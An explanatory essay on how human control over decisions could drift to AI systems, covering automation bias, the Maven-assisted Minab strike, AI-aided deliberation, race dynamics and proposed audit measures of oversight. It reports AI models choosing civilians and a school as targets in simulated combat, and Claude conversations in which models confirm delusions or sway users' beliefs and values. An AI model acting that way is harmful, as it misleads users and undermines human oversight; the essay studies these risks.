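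### Choice and drift

Citizens can legitimately hand over decisions that they don't understand in detail. In 1998 Britain's parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Few voters can follow the Bank's forecasts, but their representatives debated the law and can repeal it. The government sets the inflation target, and if inflation misses it by more than a percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter. If a parliament gave an AI system a similar job on similar terms, an instrumentalist could approve as long as it worked, and many proceduralists could at least accept how the decision to delegate was made. Danaher would still object that people couldn't follow the system's reasoning.

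Control can drift to machines without anyone deciding to hand it over. Suppose a city council buys software to check its budget for errors. A few years later the software also drafts the budget, because it is faster, and the officials who used to draft it retire. Councillors still vote on the budget and are free to reject it, but nobody on the staff can write another one, so rejecting it would leave the city without a budget. Nobody ever proposed that software should decide how the city spends its money. This is gradual disempowerment on a small scale, and it would be hard to see because the councillors still vote.

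The right to take back a delegated decision is of little use unless people can still do the work. The Bank of England's powers are easy to revoke because the Treasury employs economists who could set interest rates next month. A city that let its software draft everything might need years to recruit and train replacements. A delegation can therefore begin as a choice and continue only because no one is able to reverse it. Voters might approve an automated traffic system for five years, but if the last traffic engineer left in the third, the city might have no one to take over when the term ended.

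*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) treats this as a separate question of legitimacy, because a decision made now can lock in technology or concentrate power in ways that future citizens can't undo. A large majority today would not settle the question, since the people who have to live with the system in 30 years may not have been born at the time of the vote.

Believing that a handover is inevitable could have the same effect as drift. Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. Ball told an audience at Harvard that people share this view because they think it will happen, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity*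 (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who expects AI to rule humanity permanently and says, "It's not my preferred outcome." If enough people in such positions think this way, they could build a system of government that few of them would have voted for.

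## Ways to keep human deliberation in charge of fast systems

A handover to machines looks less inevitable if people have workable ways to stay in charge of systems that act faster than they do. People could approve each decision, set rules in advance for machines to follow, use AI to speed up their own deliberation, or pass laws that slow the machines down. Governments have tried all of these to some extent, with mixed results.

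### Approving every decision

The simplest rule is that nothing takes effect until a person has approved it. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, twenty reviewers who each work eight hours can spend 58 seconds on each decision. If it makes a million, they have 0.6 seconds for each, long enough to read about two words. Spending five minutes on each of a million decisions would take more than 10,000 reviewers.

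An agency could check a sample instead. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and one in 1,000 is wrong. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of the 1,000 mistakes, enough to roughly estimate the error rate, but the other 990 or so would go through. The agency would catch more if software picked out doubtful cases for review, but it would still miss those where the software was confident and wrong.

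The job is also dull, because each of the 20 reviewers sees 500 sampled decisions a day and comes across a mistake about every other day. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed 59% of such events, while students without an aid noticed 97%. Experts are also prone to automation bias. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced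 got 20% right and the most experienced 45%. A good system would make mistakes far less often than the aids in such experiments, which would probably make people less watchful.

Many governments rely on human oversight of their algorithms. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require it and concluded in 2022 that most people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. The policies may even do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to justify flawed software and to blame the official who used it. Green would require agencies to show evidence, before using software, that it suits the task and that its overseers can catch its errors.

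More modestly, the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, and it generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote facial recognition. Neither measure reliably prevents automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

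### Maven and the strike on Minab

The US military's Maven system, built by Palantir, combines satellite images with other intelligence to suggest targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February 2026. That day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children.

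The cause is less certain, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). That headline goes further than the officials, who listed AI as one cause among several. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

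Even if Petraeus is right, we still don't know how much the software contributed. A person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on it. We would need to know how long that person had to decide, what information was available, and whether anyone could have stopped the strike.

Lack of time would not justify a hasty review. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. A military that fires missiles costing roughly $2 million each can afford that, and a building won't move during the review. But a longer review would not have saved the school if the reviewers had only the same outdated images. They needed information from outside the system, such as a recent photograph or advice from someone who knew the town.

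US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help because software can compare thousands of sites with recent images, but it will help less if the people approving strikes trust the new checks as readily as they trusted the old recommendations.

Evidence from elsewhere gives little reason to assume AI makes targeting safer. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early uses of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year it started Maven, so the increase may have had other causes. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites tests by the company Vals in which leading AI models chose civilians,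 ambulances and a real Iranian school as targets in simulated combat.

The United States and China have both endorsed human control in general terms. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged at the White House in September 2026 that AI stay "under human control". After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second is weaker because a president could approve a bombing campaign and leave the decisions about all 1,000 targets to software.

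According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A narrower agreement from 2024, in which Xi and Joe Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, is easier to interpret because such decisions would be extremely rare and it would be clear which ones the agreement covered.

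### Setting rules slowly and applying them fast

People can also argue about the rules instead of individual decisions, as they do with circuit breakers that halt trading. In the imagined city where software sets 1.44 million noise limits a day, the council could tell the software to minimise disturbed sleep and keep every limit between 45 and 65 decibels. It could also forbid changes of more than three decibels in ten minutes, and require a return to fixed limits if a tenth of the sensors failed.

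If the council reviews these rules twice a year, each version governs about 260 million limits. An afternoon spent debating the formula therefore has far more influence than one spent checking individual limits. A mistake in the formula is also more serious, because the software may repeat it millions of times before the next review.

This approach can work in emergencies, even though they leave little time to talk. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly of citizens meet beforehand to set the limits within which officials may act. An assembly could also judge afterwards whether the officials acted properly.

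The main weakness is that nobody can foresee every case. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, points out that legal theorists have long worked on this problem, because judges must also apply general words to situations lawmakers never imagined. Caputo cites the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that people making rules for the future have two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim".

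In Hart's example, a rule bans vehicles from a park to keep it peaceful, and a child arrives with an electric toy car. The lawmakers did not foresee the toy, which is ignorance of fact. They also never decided how much peace they would give up for children's enjoyment, which is indeterminacy of aim. More information about the car can't reveal their view on that tradeoff, because they had not yet formed one.

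Both problems would come up in the city. Suppose gas leaks into a street at 11 p.m., firefighters wake the residents with loudspeakers, and the software fines the fire service. The mistake is embarrassing but easy to correct, since everyone knows what the council would have wanted. But suppose a car kills a teenager, and 300 people gather at the crossing at midnight to sing. The council has never weighed sleep against mourning. If the software enforces the limit, it treats a vigil like a loud party. If it makes an exception, it settles that question of values itself. If it waits for instructions, the vigil will be over before the council meets. The software would also have to detect that the case was unusual, which is hard when its only evidence is a sound level.

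Caputo thinks AI developers can learn from how judges fill such gaps. Some developers already train models on written principles, a method called Constitutional AI, while others give models decided cases to reason from by analogy. A judge ruling on the vigil would also use principles and earlier cases, and would give reasons that guided later judges. The comparison is useful, but software could apply a new interpretation to 1,000 streets within a minute. Courts usually decide one case at a time, and the loser may appeal before many others follow the ruling.

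The city could let the software make exceptions that expire after one night, and require it to report each one to the council with its reasons. The software would still decide in the moment, but the council would decide whether the exception became a rule. This is acceptable for noise limits because a wrong exception disturbs one night's sleep, but it would not be acceptable for an air strike. Stopping conditions also require a safe state for the system to return to. A noise system can go back to fixed limits and an exchange can close, but a hospital can't switch off its ventilators while people deliberate.

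### Speeding up deliberation with AI

The council could cope with surprises better if it revised its rules more often, but group discussion takes a long time. If 100 people speak for five minutes each, the meeting lasts more than eight hours, and with 10,000 people it would last about 833 hours. AI could shorten the process by finding points of agreement, so each participant has much less to read.

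The best-known test is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of small groups, typically of five people, each wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used those predictions to pick a winner. Members then criticised the winning statement in writing, and the system revised it.

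The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, equivalent to four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly divided question. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population.

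A preference of 56% is a small advantage, and the human mediators were other participants who could earn a bonus, not professionals. The stronger argument for the machine is speed, since it can write statements for thousands of groups at once. But the participants never spoke to each other, and no government was going to act on their conclusions. The system also did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

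Later work suggests that many people would rather not participate. In a survey experiment by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025), 1,850 people in Germany read about deliberation in which either AI or humans handled tasks such as moderation. Those who read about AI were less willing to participate and expected the discussion to be worse. Attitudes may change with experience, but a faster process is of limited use if the people whose views it needs don't take part.

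AI-assisted methods also need a way to combine opinions. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) made an early case for using AI to align powerful institutions with the "will of humanity", but did not say which way of combining preferences was right. The choice matters because a rule that selects the statement most people like may produce a different policy from one that protects the person who would lose most.

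In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed in August 2026 that humanity use such tools to decide what AI is for. Companies with hundreds of millions of users would first have their AI models ask people what the technology should and should never do, which could produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. People would then test and revise the draft in AI-facilitated online discussions. If time allowed, citizens' assemblies and referendums around the world would follow, leading to a global assembly that could ratify or replace the draft.

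Landemore's evidence is encouraging but limited. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans, and a model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than the standard one. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In 2025, an AI interviewer questioned almost 81,000 Claude users in a week. Consultation can be this fast, but people who each talk to an AI interviewer do not hear one another's reasons, so Landemore's initial consultation would be closer to a very large survey than to deliberation.

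Landemore acknowledges that users of AI products do not represent humanity, that the companies would be running a consultation about their own business, and that the models may distort the result. The Economist compared 25 models with survey data from 88 countries and found that their answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent. Landemore would have several models check each other, break results down by region, and involve the United Nations so that companies did not own the process. The constitution would have no legal force. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would work mostly by embarrassing those who ignored it.

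Deliberation had a more immediate effect in Taiwan. In March 2024 the digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, invited people by text message to discuss fraudulent online advertising, and about 450 of them met online in small groups. Parliament passed an anti-fraud law that July. That was impressively fast, but fighting fraud is relatively uncontroversial. Ireland's citizens' assembly considered abortion, a much more divisive question, and 19 months passed between its first meeting and the referendum in 2018.

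The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* criticises the focus on temporary, randomly selected groups and argues that researchers should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. The objection is serious because an assembly disbands when its work is done, while a party or union can keep pressing a government that ignores its recommendations. The two approaches can also be combined. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses digital tools to involve citizens, won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026 with almost 7% of the vote, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*. Many of the party's bills cover minor matters that few people oppose, such as offering men the HPV vaccine.

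### Slowing the machines by law

Better deliberation won't help if anyone who waits for it loses to competitors. In the delegation game between two firms, each abandoned review, although both would have been better off if both had kept it. A law that fined unreviewed decisions could change that. Similarly, US and European regulations generally require at least two pilots on an airliner, so no airline there can undercut the others by flying with one.

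Tang makes a similar case for AI in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026). If companies rely on voluntary pledges, the first to stop lets a less careful rival move ahead, so they need shared rules. Tang compares this with protecting the ozone layer, where companies did little until the Montreal Protocol set a deadline for phasing out the chemicals that damaged it.

Whether only law can solve the problem depends on what the companies and governments want. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang describe the race as a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and leaves only out of fear that another will.

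Suppose two AI companies each gain 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 3 and the other gets nothing. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p expects 4p from slowing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Slowing is better when p is more than two thirds. With five rivals, any of which could break the deal by racing, it is harder to trust that all of them will slow down. Even if each is independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all five will is only 59%.

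Reliable inspection could solve this without punishment, because companies that saw the others slowing would want to slow too. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a company would race even when certain that its rival had slowed. The agreement would then need a penalty to hold. Trump seems to see the contest with China this way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). In five national polls that year, between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

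Even in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, someone has to check that both are cooperating. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang reply that these evaluators will not reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and set the risk limits they apply. They call for a citizens' assembly that is independent of companies and governments and represents humanity's diversity. Such an assembly might be more widely trusted, but its members would need technical inspectors to tell them what was happening in a data centre, and the American and Chinese governments could ignore its findings.

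Arms control inspectors could measure some of what treaties banned, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet-designed missiles that looked the same from outside, although a treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The Montreal Protocol also restricted substances that can be measured. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of a banned chemical had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

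Laws that protect human review will work better if they set requirements inspectors can measure, such as a minimum number of reviewers or a compulsory waiting period. These are easier to enforce than a duty of "meaningful" oversight because an inspector can count the reviewers and check how long each case stayed open, but can't see whether anyone thought carefully. Neither requirement guarantees careful thought, since a reviewer can spend the waiting period on something else.

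The disadvantage of slowing down alone varies widely. Countries don't compete over parole, so one that requires a judge to decide every case loses nothing to its neighbours. A software company that keeps human reviewers may lose less than it fears, given that programmers who wrote 17 times as much code released only 30% more. A country that paused its most advanced AI research could lose a military advantage. The case for an international agreement is strongest there, but governments are also least willing to make one. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

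### Matching the method to the decision

Slowing everything would be wasteful. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. Safe tools such as translation should keep accelerating, while computing power intended for poorly understood systems should go to safer uses. How much control people need over decisions depends partly on how easily they can undo them, how many there are, and whether people agree on the goal.

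| Kind of decision | Suitable method | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and hard to undo, such as an air strike or a prison sentence | A person approves each one | Time, authority and information from outside the system |
| Frequent and easy to correct, such as a noise limit | Machines follow rules that people set in advance | Regular review and a safe state to return to |
| A choice between values, such as sleep against mourning | People deliberate, with AI to help them do it faster | A decision-maker who is bound to respond |
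| A safeguard that competitors are tempted to drop, such as human review | A law that covers all the competitors | Something that inspectors can measure |

Some decisions don't fit any row well. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and shooting down an airliner by mistake is irreversible. Advance rules are probably the only option, despite the risk of an unforeseen case. But many decisions are urgent only because someone has chosen to make a large number of them quickly. For these, an institution can start with the time a careful review takes and work out how many decisions it can make. If each review takes half an hour, 20 reviewers can handle 320 decisions in an eight-hour day. An air force that wants to strike 1,000 targets a day must then hire more reviewers or strike fewer targets.

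## How to tell which way a society is moving

Testing what people can still change is more useful than counting officials, signatures and public hearings, because an institution can keep all of these long after they stop making any difference. An air force that hires enough reviewers, for example, still has to find out whether they catch mistakes.

### Four measures

The *unreviewed share* is the proportion of decisions, weighted by what is at stake, that an institution makes without effective review. If wᵢ is the stake in decision i, and rᵢ is 1 when someone effectively reviewed it and 0 otherwise, the share is

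U = Σ wᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

Decisions are weighted because most official ones are trivial, but whoever chooses the weights influences the result. Money is a convenient weight, but £1,000 matters more to a poor family than to a rich one, and no sum captures what is at stake in a prison sentence. An institution should therefore also publish the figure for each kind of decision separately.

The *catch rate* tests whether reviewers are actually checking the files. An outside auditor plants errors in some of them and counts how many the reviewers find. Airports already do something similar with X-ray machines that occasionally add the image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag. In 2015, undercover testers reportedly got mock weapons or explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the testers had formally gone through security each time.

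The auditor has to keep planted errors rare, because planting too many would make reviewers more watchful than they normally are. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If reviewers miss a planted error, the auditor has to withdraw it before it costs anyone money.

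The *objection effect* is how often public objection changes a decision or the rule behind it. Changes to decisions and changes to rules need to be counted separately, as Australia's "Robodebt" scheme showed. The government calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across the year, which produced false debts for many people with irregular work. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that the method had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, so the rulings stood for the people in those cases, but it kept using the method on others until late 2019.

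Finally, a *take-back drill* tests whether people could do the work again. Staff run a service without its AI system for a set period, and the auditor measures how much of the normal work they finish at normal accuracy.

### An invented benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. Of these, 80,000 are changes of address or payment date, with about £10 at stake in each. Another 18,000 are new claims worth £4,000 each, and 2,000 are decisions to stop someone's payments, worth £10,000 each. The total at stake is £92.8 million. An AI system recommends every decision, and an official approves every one.

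In the first year, five officials effectively review 90% of the new claims and all the decisions to stop payments. They approve everything else with a click. The unreviewed decisions are worth £8 million, or 9% of the total. By the fifth year, four of the officials have retired and the agency has not replaced them. The remaining official effectively reviews 10% of the new claims and a quarter of the decisions to stop payments. Unreviewed decisions are now worth £80.6 million, or 87% of the total. If every decision counted equally, whatever its value, the unreviewed share would rise much less, from 82% to 98%.

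The auditor plants 200 errors a year among the 20,000 serious files (new claims and decisions to stop payments). Officials catch 164 of them (82%) in the first year and 20 (10%) in the fifth, each with a margin of error of about five percentage points. They effectively review 91% of the serious files in the first year and 11.5% in the fifth, so in both years they catch nearly nine in ten of the errors in the files they actually review. The last official is about as careful as her colleagues were, but she doesn't have time to read most of the files, so hiring four people would help and more training would make little difference.

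Suppose claimants send an agency 1,000 objections in the first year, of which 300 succeed and lead to six rule changes. By the fifth year, AI has made objections easier to write, and the agency receives 3,000. Only 90 succeed, and no rules change. The lower success rate could be good news if the agency's software had become more accurate. An auditor could check this by giving a random sample of rejected objections to an independent panel. If the panel upheld a quarter of them, the agency would be turning away people who were right.

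In a normal week the agency has 400 serious cases. When it switches off the software for a week in the first year, the five officials decide 300 of them. In the fifth year, the one remaining official decides 40. At the old pace she would have decided 60, so most of the drop comes from having fewer staff and a little from lack of practice.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that an official formally approved | 100% | 100% |
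| Unreviewed share, by value | 9% | 87% |
| Planted errors that officials caught | 82% | 10% |
| Objections that changed a decision | 30% | 3% |
| Rules that changed after objections | 6 | 0 |
| Serious cases decided without software in a week | 75% | 10% |

An annual report that gave only the approval rate would show no change at all.

A high unreviewed share is not alarming by itself. If objections still changed the rules and staff could still pass the drill, the public would control the agency's software roughly as Parliament controls the Bank of England. The drill probably matters most, because an agency that passes it can reverse its other mistakes. Managers would be tempted to cheat on all these measures, for instance by bringing back retired staff for the week of the drill, so the auditor should choose the errors and the week without warning them.

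### What companies and governments measure now

No country appears to publish all four measures for a major public service. The most detailed evidence on whether people are losing influence to AI concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on the theory of gradual disempowerment.

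They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI model might persuade her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife. Or she might know the facts and her own values but, short of time, ask the model to write her public comment, which then misstates her position.

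A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for harm. For example, letting Claude correct a mistaken belief counted as no potential, and Claude confirming a delusion counted as severe.

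Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The rates for value judgments and actions were lower but above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

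In 0.048% of conversations people had visibly adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions they seemed to regret or that went against their values. Some had sent messages Claude wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because a person who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but those would be especially hard to detect, since someone who has absorbed another's values may feel no regret.

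The ratings are less reliable than they appear. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who marked every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the right answer for all but the "severe" ones. The filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies that train models to please users may therefore train those models to take over more of the users' judgment. This supports the idea that people would hand over conversation voluntarily and gradually,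 for convenience.

Delegation is far more common than disempowerment in this sense. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that researchers examined about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks. Both findings can hold because someone can delegate an important task and check the result. Sharma and colleagues also say that losing a skill need not be disempowering, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars once GPS exists. The take-back drill is a stricter test. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly in case someone attacked the satellites.

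*Who's in Charge?* does not cover institutions. A claimant whose benefits stop because of the agency's software never talks to a chatbot, so she would not appear in its data. But Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to institutions. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with independent AI agents. If those teams work faster but their output drifts away from what their human members value, important work could move away from those values too. To test this, researchers would need to compare what teams produce with what their members say they wanted.

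AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research and development AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

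The rise is striking, but the figure is weak evidence about control, because work that Claude leads could still get thorough human review, or hardly any. The figure also measures a share of work, whereas the unreviewed share would give a decision to release a dangerous model more weight than a hundred bug fixes. And Anthropic's models did both the work and the rating. Anthropic's figures on oversight are closer to what we need, and they would be more convincing if the outside evaluators it plans to bring in planted some errors of their own.

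METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has already carried out one outside check, spending 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Depending on the analysis, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. That reason is plausible, but the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that nobody else can check.

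OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar trends and says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Like the approval rate at the benefits agency, this describes who has formal authority. It would be more informative to know how often those people reject their AI systems' recommendations. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

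Some governments publish lists of the algorithms and AI systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Netherlands opened a national one in 2022. In February 2024, Britain made it compulsory for central government departments to register their algorithms, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 records in January 2025. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, leaving out most military and intelligence uses. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but systems for policing and migration go in a section that the public can't see.

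A longer register may only mean that officials have become more honest about software they already used. Registers also give each system one line, whether it is a chatbot that answers questions about bin collection or a program that stops benefits. Britain's form includes a question about how people review a system's output, but the benefits agency could truthfully answer, in both years, that an official approves every decision. A register would be much more useful if it also included the number of decisions, the number that officials overruled and the date of the last drill.

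### What control means, and whose counts

A loss of control is hard to measure without a definition of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize most writing about the danger for not giving one. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if faulty software disrupts the food supply. The agency's last official reliably achieves the goal of approving every decision, but she has little control over the decisions because her approval is almost a foregone conclusion, whatever they contain.

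Chin and colleagues think control requires four things. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough different responses to handle whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety. For instance, an official who can only approve or reject claims cannot handle a claimant who deserves half a payment. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must fit together. The catch rate mostly tests sensing, while the objection effect tests whether the public can still change the goals.

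Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask when such a loss becomes permanent. In their view delegation alone is not enough, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment is permanent when people have lost both their influence over civilization's long-term direction and any realistic means of getting it back. They also describe a gap between capability and control,

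G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

but acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so for the world as a whole the formula is shorthand.

For a single agency, we can measure C_AI as the number of serious cases the software decides in a week and C_control as the number officials can effectively review. The gap is 400 − 364 = 36 in the first year and 400 − 46 = 354 in the fifth. The software decides the same number of cases in both years, so the gap grew only because the staff shrank. A society that tracked only the progress of AI would miss this growth.

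Any such measure also has to settle whose influence counts. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed measuring influence by how much information someone's actions can carry into the future state of the world. Suppose a city must choose one of eight budgets. If software chooses and nobody can affect its choice, people have no influence. If the mayor chooses alone, human influence is three bits, or three yes-or-no choices. If a million residents debate and vote, their influence as a group is also three bits. A measure that only compared people with machines would therefore give the mayor's rule and the vote the same score.

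That is why "humans remain in control" can be true without being reassuring. OpenAI's employees set its research priorities. At the benefits agency, a minister who wanted lower spending might be getting it, while claimants could change nothing. Chin and colleagues accept that control is relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it. An auditor could therefore report the objection effect separately for claimants, staff, companies and ministers. If only ministers' objections changed rules, the agency would be under human control, but public quiet would have begun.

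### Evidence for and against, and other causes

An observation supports the claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose someone thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being right. If growing use of AI in government is 95% likely if the claim is right and 90% likely if it is wrong, seeing that growth should raise her estimate only to about 10.5%. If widespread failure in take-back drills is 60% likely if the claim is right and 15% likely if it is wrong, seeing it should raise her estimate to about 31%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why most news about AI's progress is weak evidence on this question.

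| Where to look | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | Catch rates fall for serious decisions in many countries | Agencies automate routine cases and keep catch rates high for serious ones |
| Public objections | People keep objecting but fewer rules change | Arguments move to the rules that software follows, and change them |
| Reversals | Services fail drills, or stop for weeks when software breaks | Governments withdraw systems and staff take the work back |
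| Competition | Institutions that keep effective review lose out to those that drop it | Institutions that keep it do about as well, or better |
| Friendship | People who use AI to handle messages see and call friends less | They spend the time they save with other people |

Even the observations in the middle column could have other causes. The United States has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005, which leaves many towns with no reporter covering the council. Britain's Conservative Party had nearly three million members in the early 1950s and about 130,000 in 2024. In US time-use surveys, time spent with friends fell from about 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 34 in 2019, before AI could write people's messages. Governments also silence people deliberately, and people sometimes stop objecting because they are satisfied.

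Timing can rule out some of these explanations. If objections had already been falling for ten years when an agency bought its software, the software did not start the decline. Researchers can also compare places that automate at different times. Suppose two similar councils each changed 20 rules a year after public objections. Three years after one automates its planning office, it changes 8 a year, while the other, which has not automated, changes 15. Something that affected both councils, such as the closure of a regional newspaper, could explain a fall of five in each. Automation might explain the further fall of seven in the council that automated.

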